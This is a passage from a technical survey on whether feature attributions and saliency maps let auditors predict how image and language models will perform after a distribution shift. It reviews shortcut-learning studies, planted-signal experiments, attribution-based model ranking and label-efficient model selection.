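When $q$ drops from $q_0$ to $q_1$, accuracy drops by $r(q_0-q_1)$. Suppose a model follows the tag for 40% of patients, and the tag is right 95% of the time in the first hospital but only 50% in the next. Accuracy then falls by 0.4 × 0.45, or 18 percentage points. If $q$ stays the same, accuracy doesn't fall, even if the model uses a blatant shortcut. Attribution scores can help the auditor estimate only $r$. She can measure $q_0$ on the audit data once she knows what the shortcut is, but she has to estimate $q_1$ from what she knows about the next hospital.

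### Failures confirmed on new data

In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington audited models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They built a model typical of dozens in the literature, made hundreds of variants, and tested them on X-rays from new sources, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Accuracy fell by half, according to the university's Allen School of computer science (2021). The team then computed saliency maps, which display attributions as a picture. Some maps highlighted the lungs, and others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image.

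Besides making the maps, the team used image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and the altered images typically fooled the models. They also swapped the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the models' performance depended on it. The team made the maps after seeing accuracy drop on outside data, so the maps helped to explain a failure that was already known. *Automatic COVID-19 Diagnosis Based on Chest Radiography and Deep Learning* (2022) also reports both saliency maps and tests on outside data. The maps rarely highlighted the lungs, and on other datasets the models detected between 4% and 80% of the actual cases.

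Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, came closer to a forecast. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model pre-trained on radiology images and their captions. All the positive training images came from one collection, and 94% of the negative ones came from another. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. On test images from the first collection alone, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier flagged about ten of only 25 negative images (40%) as positive.

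To see what PubMedCLIP relied on, the team used BiLRP, a method that takes the similarity a model computes between two images and divides it among pairs of image regions. In their examples, the model gave two COVID-positive X-rays a high similarity because both carried text annotations. The team could see this without knowing where the images came from, though an auditor who had that information could have found the weakness by comparing accuracy across the two collections.

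They next examined three general image models trained without task labels. They tested classifiers built on these models under conditions where the suspected shortcut no longer helped. For trucks, they added a logo to every image. For fish, they kept only images with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

| Model | Truck maps highlighted | Truck accuracy | With logos | Fish maps highlighted | Fish accuracy | With people |
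|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | a logo | 85.0% | 80.5% | faces | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | the truck | 74.8% | 74.5% | people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | the truck | 80.2% | 80.2% | people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised model | – | 83.8% | 83.2% | – | 86.2% | 84.2% |

An auditor who had seen the truck maps could have predicted that, of the three models, only CLIP would perform worse. The fish maps were less informative because they highlighted people for all three models, but the losses ranged from 2.7 to 7.5 points. The supervised model also lost 2 points, perhaps because fish are harder to identify when people are in the picture.

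The team then removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, and accuracy on the trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. This is stronger evidence than the map, because reducing the reliance on text also reduced the failure. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde et al., 2025) also reports finding and repairing shortcuts in several kinds of image model, using four medical datasets.

Kauffmann and colleagues' last case was a factory inspection model that compares a product photo with photos of defect-free products. When they switched to a smoother method of shrinking the photos, which arguably improved image quality, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. An auditor who looked only at pixel attributions could easily have missed the problem, because much of the attribution was on the real defects, with some on the background. The team saw how much the model relied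 on fine-grained noise, which the smoother method removes, only when they also split the explanation into fine and coarse detail.

These tests show that the models depended on the features in question. But the team chose each new condition to disrupt a feature that its explanations had already identified, and a few successes can't show how often similar maps raise false alarms. Measuring that requires models whose shortcuts are known in advance.

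### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such models for estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. They planted a signal in the training images of a single class, using a hospital text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the bone age task, for example, they put the tag "MGH" on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

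To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they took images without the signal that the model did not assign to the chosen class $j$. They then added the signal and counted how often the output switched to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score}=P(\text{output is } j \text{ with the signal}\mid\text{output is not } j \text{ without it})$$

A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The tests covered Integrated Gradients and three other gradient-based methods, but not SHAP.

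To compare two attribution maps, they used a standard measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. They made four comparisons:

- **Known signal:** a spurious model's map against an ideal map that highlights only the signal, for images that contain it. A high value is good.
- **False alarm, ideal map:** a normal model's map against the same ideal map. A high value is bad, because the map highlights a signal that the model does not rely on.
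- **False alarm, two models:** a normal model's map against a spurious model's, for images that contain the signal. A high value is again bad.
- **Unknown signal:** a normal model's map against a spurious model's, for images without the signal. A high value means that nothing in the map would alert an auditor.

Integrated Gradients gave these values:

| Signal and task | Known signal | False alarm, ideal map | False alarm, two models | Unknown signal |
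|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, bone age | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Tag, knees | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Tag, dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Blur, bone age | 0.19 | – | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Blur, knees | 0.17 | – | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Blur, dogs | 0.31 | – | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Stripes and the tag gave similar results. How an auditor can use such maps depends on whether she suspects the shortcut and whether any of her images contain it.

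### When the auditor suspects the shortcut

Suppose she suspects the tag and has images that contain it. The maps for spurious models do highlight the tag, but the maps for normal models can match the ideal map about as well or better. In the dog task, Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 for spurious models and 0.77 for normal ones, while plain gradients scored 0.71 and 0.76. Integrated Gradients showed a clear gap only in the bone age task, 0.67 against 0.46. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it, at least without a normal model for comparison.

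*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes such a comparison. Its method divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by their attributions, and compares the rankings from the model under audit, a baseline trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. This can help locate a shortcut, but it requires labels for the attribute. An auditor who has those labels and balanced test data can measure the loss of accuracy on that data directly.

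She can also run a simpler test, which Adebayo and colleagues used to sort their models. She can add the tag to images that lack it, or paint over it where it appears, and see whether the output changes. The share of outputs that switch is a rough estimate of $r$. Completeness means that if she explains a tagged image with its untagged version as the baseline, the Integrated Gradients or SHAP scores add up to the change in output that the tag causes. The same test measures that change by running the model on both versions, without computing attributions.

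Direct testing also works for shortcuts that have no particular location, such as background blur. The attribution maps barely highlighted the blurred background even when the model relied on it, with values of 0.17 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients. But anyone who suspects blur can blur some backgrounds and check whether the output changes.

She can also test whether the data contain a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models, called "detectives", that each detect one image property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, any model trained on that dataset could do the same without learning anything about the disease. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset put together by computer scientists, and none in three datasets curated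 by medical professionals. The test shows whether $q_0$ is above chance, but not whether a given model uses the shortcut.

Attribution maps work best when an auditor can name a shortcut and edit it in or out of an image, but that is also when they add the least, because the auditor can use those edits to test for the shortcut directly.

### When the shortcut is visible but nobody suspects it

Maps could be more useful for suggesting shortcuts to investigate. An auditor who has never thought about hospital tags might notice a bright patch over one, as DeGrave and colleagues noticed text and arrows.

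Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, or scores from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user has defined. A fourth set saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were as follows:

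| Shown to participants | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for participants who did not know about the signal. That is fair if the standard is rejecting the spurious model, since a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. But the maps had some use, because participants who saw them rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, whereas uninformed participants who saw only predictions rated both the same. Surprisingly, a warning about possible signals did not lower the rating that people who saw the maps gave the spurious model. Only TCAV users who had received the warning gave it a median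 rating below 3.

False alarms are the other difficulty. In a much-cited 2019 case, a map for a horse-versus-car task highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class. Many took this as proof that attribution maps expose shortcuts. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) offers some support. It planted a patch in a growing share of the dog pictures used for training, then pasted the patch onto test pictures of ships. As the share grew, accuracy on the patched ships fell, and more of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside the patch. But the model also saw the patch more often in training, so the scores could have followed the patch's frequency instead of the model's reliance on it.

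Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated the two. They trained three groups of models using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. For the first group, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For the second, they put it on half of each, so it was equally common overall but carried no information about the answer. The third group's pictures had no watermarks. They measured performance as the probability that a model scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, where guessing would give 50%.

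| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| On half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first group had clearly learned a shortcut. It lost 13 points when the watermark became uninformative but only 6 when the watermark disappeared, while the second group lost none. A good forecast therefore also depends on how the shift changes the watermark.

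Clark and colleagues then computed attributions with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, an approximation to SHAP for neural networks. When a test image had a watermark, the watermarked pixels received about twice the average importance in all three groups. An auditor who flagged every model with a highlighted watermark would have correctly flagged every model in the first group but wrongly flagged every model in the second. With Gradient SHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 63% of the variation in the watermark's importance across the three groups. Whether the model had learned the watermark as a shortcut or as an uninformative mark explained only 2%. The 2% seems to have been calculated from images with and without watermarks together, which would dilute any difference between models, but the two groups' scores were also hard to tell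 apart on watermarked images alone.

The models in the third group had never seen a watermark, yet their attributions highlighted it most strongly. These models also lost up to 5 points on watermarked images, so the highlighting was at least partly warranted. A model may respond to an unfamiliar mark without having learned any shortcut.

Clark and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to salience: the methods highlight bright or sharp-edged areas regardless of what the model has learned. When they reversed the colour coding so that bright pixels had low values, Gradient SHAP gave the watermark less importance instead of more. The choice of baseline may partly explain this, because Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP both scale a pixel's score by its distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, any pixel coded near zero gets a score near zero, however strongly the model responds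 to it.

In a second experiment, the shortcut was the overall lightness of pictures of animals and vehicles. Performance fell from 96.8% to 64.3% when lightness stopped being informative. Attributions computed before the shift did not predict this drop, because the importance of lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was and hardly differed between models that had learned the shortcut and those that had not.

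False alarms about visible marks need not do much harm if the auditor treats a map as a hint. If a map highlights a watermark, she can edit it out and rerun the model, which would clear most of the second group with little work. She can't do this for shortcuts that a map doesn't make visible, such as lightness or blur. Shortcuts that differ from image to image are also hard to spot. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that auditors who combine attributions across a dataset assume that the shortcut contributes in the same places in every image.

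### When no image contains the shortcut

An auditor may also have no images with the shortcut and no idea that it exists, for example if a vendor trained the model on tagged X-rays and she audits it on untagged ones. Adebayo and colleagues' unknown-signal measure covers this case. The results are inconclusive, though they read them as showing that the methods fail to reveal the problem. For Integrated Gradients and the tag, the similarity between the maps of spurious and normal models was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But two normal models might differ just as much, and an auditor who has only one model can't make the comparison anyway.

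Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, showed how hard such values are to interpret. They invented an ideal explainer, whose maps highlight the shortcut only if the model uses it, and a useless one, whose maps are noise. The unknown-signal measure was nearly the same for both, at 0.991 for the ideal explainer and 0.996 for the useless one.

The paper's own measure replaces visual similarity with a prediction task. For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They computed Integrated Gradients maps for 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier to tell from a single map which kind of model produced it. The score is the classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 models. Guessing gives 50%, and the noise maps scored 51%.

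The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The hardest test used images that lacked the signal and came from classes unrelated to it.

| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
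|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Because half the models were spurious, sensitivity and specificity add up to roughly twice the accuracy. The sum was between 118% and 138% on the hardest dSprites images, compared with 100% for guessing, and close to the maximum of 200% on 3dshapes. The maps therefore contained information about a shortcut that was absent from the image. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person looking at these maps would see no obvious sign of it.

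This is consistent with the user study, since a classifier can pick up patterns that people miss. It also fits Clark and colleagues' results, in which the first group of models gave the watermark slightly more importance than the second. That difference was too small to see but very consistent. Bilodeau and colleagues' near-chance results are compatible too, because they concern a rule applied to one feature's score, whereas this classifier uses the whole map and learns from many models.

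However, the classifier would be of limited use to an auditor. Some of the images didn't contain the shortcut, but the classifier had been trained on 70 models that relied on it. To build a classifier for a hospital tag, an auditor would have to train dozens of models on tagged X-rays, and she would only do that if she already suspected the tag. A classifier trained on models that rely on squares would help her much more if it also detected models that rely on stripes, but the main experiments use the same signal for training and testing.

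It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Cardozo and colleagues say the comparison models were trained on a clean dataset. If the signal was absent from that dataset, the classifier may have learned to recognise the effects of training on altered images, whether or not a model relied on the alteration. Clark and colleagues' second group of models would be a good check, because the watermark appeared as often in their training data as in the first group's, but they learned no harmful shortcut from it. If the classifier could still tell the two groups apart on images without watermarks, it could warn of reliance on the shortcut. Otherwise, it would flag harmless models along with harmful ones.

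## Ranking models by how well they will handle new data

An auditor often has several candidate models that are about equally accurate on the audit data and needs to know which will do best after a shift. Ranking the models is easier than predicting how much accuracy each will lose. Attributions might help because they can differ between equally accurate models. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) trained a series of models on 10,000 simulated credit scores. All had low error, but their SHAP values differed, sometimes enough to rank the features in a different order.

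In the toy example, an auditor who knew which feature the correct answer would follow could identify the model that would stay accurate from marginal scores alone. The most direct test of this idea on trained networks is from 2022 and used models that are small by current standards.

### From a suspected shortcut to a ranking

*Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2022) uses ten labelled examples from the new data to try to predict which of two language models will do better on all of it.

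They start by naming a shortcut that the models may have learned. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model may answer yes whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first, which is wrong for "The lawyer beside the artist smiled" and "The artist smiled". They then design a score $f$ that turns the attributions for one example into a single number, which should be high when the model follows the shortcut. In this case $f$ compares the attributions of the words that the two sentences share. Finally, they average the score over the ten examples:

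$$F(M)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} f\bigl(x_j,\phi_M(x_j)\bigr)$$

Here $\phi_M(x_j)$ is model $M$'s attributions on example $x_j$. The higher a model's average, the lower it ranks. The formula requires inputs from the new data but no labels.

As a proof of concept, the team used MSGS, a set of artificial sentences similar to the toy example. In one version, the positive training sentences contain both an adjective and the word "the". In the test sentences, the two no longer always occur together, and the correct answer depends on the adjective. The team summed the attributions on the adjective and the two words on either side of it, and ranked models with larger sums higher.

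An obvious alternative to attribution scores is to count each model's correct answers on the ten examples. Across three versions of MSGS, this ranked pairs of models correctly 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Attribution scores based on LIME did up to 3.6 points better, those based on SHAP did about as well, and those based on Integrated Gradients did about 2 points worse. Attributions can be especially useful when two models are close in accuracy. For two models with accuracies of 95% and 98%, counting correct answers ranked them correctly only 58% of the time, while the attribution score always did.

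### Results for related models

Two more realistic tests used existing collections of tricky sentences. HANS has one set of sentence pairs for the word-for-word shortcut and another for the clause shortcut, which is to accept any complete clause of the first sentence as true. A model using the clause shortcut would infer "The doctors ran" from a sentence that begins "Unless the doctors ran". PAWS has pairs of questions that use the same words in a different order, for example with "good" and "bad" swapped. These pairs mislead models that judge by shared words. The hand-designed score used the attributions of words such as "unless" for the clause shortcut and the average attribution of the swapped words for PAWS.

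| How the pair was ranked | PAWS | HANS, word for word | HANS, clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Hand-designed score, SHAP | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Same score, LIME | 98.2% | 88.5% | 79.4% |
| Same score, Integrated Gradients | 85.6% | 85.8% | 79.2% |

With SHAP, the hand-designed scores beat accuracy on all three sets, by 0.7 to 5.5 points. They beat it on one set with LIME and on none with Integrated Gradients. Singhal and colleagues chose SHAP for their main results because it did best in this setting, but an auditor with ten examples couldn't have made that choice in advance.

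The design of the score also matters. Another PAWS score compared the largest attributions among the swapped words instead of averaging them, and it was right only 76.2% of the time. Three scores that did not target any particular shortcut were right between 50% and 75% of the time. As Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, the auditor therefore has to know a good deal about the shift to benefit at all.

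Ranking by confidence was even worse. On PAWS it was right 9.2% of the time, so the more confident model was nearly always the worse one. Reversing the ranking would have beaten the accuracy baseline there, but on HANS the ranking was close to chance whether reversed or not, so an auditor would have had to know when to reverse it.

The models in these tests were all versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and they differed mainly in how much they had trained on the new kind of data. On HANS, they were copies of one network given between 0 and 150 steps of this training, and their accuracy on the word-for-word set rose from 67% to nearly 100%. This favours the attribution scores, because the models differ in little besides their reliance on the shortcut, whereas candidates from different vendors would differ in many other ways.

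A short calculation suggests how much the attribution scores were worth on PAWS. The four models there had accuracies of 35%, 69%, 83% and 91%, so most of the six pairs are easy to tell apart. For the closest pair, if the models' errors are independent, the better model gets more of the ten examples right 58% of the time and ties 24% of the time. With a coin flip for ties, the average over all six pairs is about 88%, close to the measured 88.7%. With 15 or 16 examples it would be 91% or 92%. Five or six more labels would therefore have been about as useful as the SHAP score. (Singhal and colleagues describe their results with 5 and 20 examples as similar, which is surprising, since the same calculation gives 83% and 93%.)

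The attribution score is more attractive when labels are slow or expensive to get. A lender can collect applications from a new region this month but may have to wait years to learn who repays. Singhal and colleagues also suggest validating a score once and then using it to rank new models on the same kind of data. This seems to be the score's most promising use, for example when a vendor regularly sends updates of one model.

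### Models with different architectures

Singhal and colleagues then compared RoBERTa with two other language models, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Averaged over HANS and PAWS, accuracy on ten examples ranked pairs correctly 61.0% of the time. An informed guess, which picks one model as the best and orders the others at random, was right 72.0% of the time. The two best attribution scores reached 83.0% and 83.1%. Both were generic and had done poorly on most of the tests with related models.

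These averages cover only three pairs of models per test set, so a single pair can change them a lot. The results for individual pairs on PAWS look much less encouraging. The two scores that reached 83% are "shared words", which compares the attributions of words that appear in both questions, and "whole question", which compares the total attributions of the two questions.

| Pair, with accuracy on PAWS | Accuracy on ten examples | Shared words | Whole question | Swapped words |
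|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa A (69.7%), ELECTRA (80.5%) | 77.4% | 0% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
| RoBERTa A (69.7%), DeBERTa (71.8%) | 54.6% | 0% | 100% | 93.4% |
| ELECTRA (80.5%), RoBERTa B (82.9%) | 55.2% | 99.6% | 0% | 65.0% |
| DeBERTa (71.8%), RoBERTa B (82.9%) | 67.2% | 99.6% | 0% | 47.6% |
| ELECTRA (80.5%), DeBERTa (71.8%) | 64.4% | 15.0% | 88.0% | 17.0% |

The shared-words score almost always ranks RoBERTa first, whether it is the weaker version A or the stronger version B. The whole-question score almost always ranks RoBERTa last. Both scores reflect a model's architecture rather than how well it handles the new data. On average over these five pairs, neither score ranks the models as well as accuracy does.

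More data would not fix this. Accuracy on ten examples is noisy and becomes more reliable with more examples, but a score that ranks the wrong model first every time on samples of ten will do the same on samples of a thousand. Singhal and colleagues conclude that attributions carry meaningful information about a model, but that this information does not always correspond to performance on new data. An auditor would need to see the score succeed on models of the same architectures before relying on it.

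### Spending labels well

Singhal and colleagues drew their ten examples at random. Since then, other researchers have found better ways to choose which examples to label. To see why this helps, suppose the candidates are the toy models that output feature 1, feature 2, OR and AND, and one of them will be right about every future case. All four agree on (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), so labels for those inputs don't help the auditor choose between them. A label for (+1, −1) rules out two of the models, and a label for (−1, +1) settles which of the remaining two is right. The auditor needs only two labels to identify the best model, whereas the marginal SHAP scores on the audit data can't distinguish OR from AND.

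Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, apply this idea to open-ended answers. Their method, Select-LLM, keeps a probability $P_j$ that model $j$ is the best, starting with equal probabilities. It then picks the question $q$ with the smallest value of

$$\sum_j\sum_k P_j\,P_k\,s\bigl(f_j(q),f_k(q)\bigr)$$

where $f_j(q)$ is model $j$'s answer and $s$ measures how similar two answers are. A small sum means that the leading candidates disagree. A person writes the correct answer $r$, and the method multiplies each $P_j$ by $\exp(s(r,f_j(q))/\tau)$, so that models with answers close to $r$ gain probability. The constant $\tau$ controls how fast the probabilities move. They are rescaled to sum to 1, and the process repeats.

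On 23 datasets with 156 language models in total, Select-LLM always needed fewer labels than the strongest alternative, by up to 82%. It uses only the models' answers, so it also works when an auditor can reach a model only through a vendor's interface. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) extends the approach to questions that arrive one at a time and reports needing up to 72% fewer labels with over 130 models.

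In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) tested CODA, a similar method for classifiers, under actual distribution shifts. Their 26 tasks included wildlife photos, tumour images, and a shift from paintings to photographs. CODA first combines the models' predictions on every unlabelled example to estimate roughly which mistakes each model makes. It then requests the labels that should reveal most about which model is best. In more than half of the tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and in over 80% with fewer than 100.

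CODA failed badly on two tasks. It eventually chose a model that always gives the same answer when the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It was also slow to identify the best model for classifying toxic comments, which got 98% of the common class right but only 54% of the rare one. Both datasets were unbalanced, more so than the method assumed. An auditor who cares about a rare class may not want the most accurate model anyway. Kay and colleagues also report that earlier methods for choosing a model without labels have been unreliable, especially in difficult real-world conditions.

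No published work appears to have tested attribution scores against these newer methods. They would be harder for attributions to outperform than the 2022 baseline, which used ten labels drawn at random.

### Agreement with human reasons

Labelled samples and Singhal and colleagues' scores both require inputs from the new data, so an auditor cannot use either to make a forecast from the audit data alone. An auditor without such inputs might instead prefer the model whose attributions look most sensible. To measure this, the auditor can ask people to highlight the words that justify the correct answer, called a rationale, and check whether those words also get high attributions. The auditor hopes that a model that relies on the same evidence as people will also be correct on new data.

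Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this with models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They trained the models on single sentences from film reviews and tested them on full film reviews and on Yelp and Amazon reviews. Across fifteen models that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation of the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, was half a point on new sentences of the original kind and 4.4 points on one set of full film reviews. Because the models scored nearly the same on the original kind of data, an auditor would want another way to rank them.

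Agreement with rationales on the original data had no clear correlation with performance on the new reviews for any dataset or attribution method the team tried. Performance on the original data did not predict performance on the new reviews either. The team then measured agreement on the new reviews themselves and again found no clear correlation. They give scatter plots but no correlation coefficients, so a weak relationship is possible. One of the two sets in the last test could hardly have shown a correlation, because it had only 50 reviews. Each review was worth about two points, and the ordinary models' scores varied by only 1.6 points.

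A second experiment is more informative, because it changed the agreement deliberately. In explanation regularisation, a model trains on two goals at once:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda L_{\text{expl}}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises attributions that differ from the human rationale, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Ferreira and colleagues measured the result with DecompX, an attribution method that was not used in training. The agreement column gives the chance, on the original data, that a highlighted word has a higher attribution than one that is not highlighted. The other columns are F1 scores.

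| Training | Agreement | Full film reviews | Yelp | IMDB film reviews | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 57.5% | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Rationales, last layer only | 57.8% | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rationales, strictly enforced across all layers | 81.3% | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

The model in the second row was trained using attributions from the attention weights of the network's last layer, which show how much that layer draws on each word. These attributions' agreement with the rationales rose from 36% to 79%, but agreement measured with DecompX hardly changed. The model had learned to match the rationales under one attribution method without relying more on the highlighted words. It performed slightly better on new reviews, mostly because fewer of the 15 runs went badly. The third model did rely more on the highlighted words, but it performed worst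 on all four sets.

An auditor who picked the model with the most human-like DecompX scores would therefore have picked the worst of the three. She could have avoided this without any new reviews, because that model was also about three points worse on the original test data. The experiment covers only one task and one base model, but it is clear evidence against treating sensible attributions as a sign of robustness.

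Training on rationales helps in some cases. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that it raised the F1 score of BERT, a 2018 language model, by 14% at recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, compared with 1% for familiar topics. Two models that read text from left to right gained nothing on the same task. The researchers found no reliable link between how much rationales help and whether the highlighted words alone are enough for the model to reach the right answer, so an auditor couldn't easily tell in advance which models would benefit.

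Attribution quality is no better a guide. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, measured how well the words an attribution method scores highest preserve a model's output when the rest of the text is removed. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, Integrated Gradients scored 0.25 on Yelp reviews and 0.41 on sentences from film reviews, while the model's F1 score fell from 96.9 to 86.8. Words chosen at random showed a similar rise, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the attributions scored higher only because the measure was easier to satisfy on the new texts.

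Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained new classifiers on only the highest-scoring words and tested whether the quality measures predicted which attribution method would produce the best classifier. The correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.97, and only four were statistically significant. With so few attribution methods to compare, only a nearly perfect correlation could reach significance. The classifiers trained on words chosen by Integrated Gradients were among the weakest, even though the method's word rankings were consistently similar for models trained on different domains. Chrysostomou and Aletras take low similarity as a sign that a model is less attached to spurious patterns. The Integrated Gradients rankings may instead have reflected the words more than the model, much as bright watermarks attracted high scores in Clark and colleagues' pictures.

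### Larger language models

Researchers have also run some of these tests on larger models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tests large language models on 3,000 HANS examples for each of three shortcuts, but it does not rank the models by attributions. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a strong correlation between a model's accuracy and its agreement with human rationales when it learns a task from a few examples. This is more favourable than Ferreira and colleagues' result, but both accuracy and agreement were measured on the same task, so the correlation does not show that agreement predicts accuracy on a different one.

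The closest recent work compares written reasons instead of attributions. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 leading language models judge which of two responses was better and list their reasons. Another language model then counted how many of the human experts' reasons each list contained. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's lists contained almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. In one case, the user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models preferred the right response, but o3-mini cited its emoji, while o3 pointed out that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name.

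This measure separated models that accuracy could not, and it ranked them similarly on general tasks and on creative writing, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Models with human-like reasons in one area therefore tend to have them in another, but the correlation doesn't show that their verdicts are more accurate there. Wang and colleagues also trained a judge to match human reasons as well as verdicts, and it beat one trained on verdicts alone by 3 and 7 points on two benchmarks. Training on reasons can therefore help a model on new data. It is still untested whether an auditor can use reasons to choose between finished models, and a model's written reasons may not describe how it reached its verdict.

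## Other predictors of behaviour after a shift

Feature attributions show which inputs an output depends on, but not the steps in between. An auditor who has a model's weights can examine those steps. If she has unlabelled inputs from after the shift, she can estimate the model's accuracy on them. If she has neither, she can alter familiar inputs and see what the model does.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule

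In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "((()". They then tested the models on strings like "))((", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

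As with the two toy features, accuracy on familiar data can't show which rule a model follows. All 270 models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, 66 models accepted every string and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 used only the first bracket to decide, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

The team looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention heads, the components that set how much a Transformer draws on each position in its input. A position is a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. A head counted as hierarchical if its attention at the end of the string put all violations on one side of some threshold and all other positions on the other, in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. Since the nesting rule forbids violations, the team expected models with such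 a head to follow the rule on new strings.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had the head. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because very few two-layer models leaned towards the counting rule anyway.

A harder test is to predict the rule for models not used to fit the predictor. Li and colleagues measured success by AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen model of the nesting type ranks above a randomly chosen model of another type, so guessing would score 0.5.

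| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer, and the strength of a penalty on large weights. An auditor who already knows how similarly trained models behave after the shift would predict a model's behaviour better by looking up its settings and ignoring its attention patterns. The patterns are useful when the model comes from a training setup she hasn't seen.

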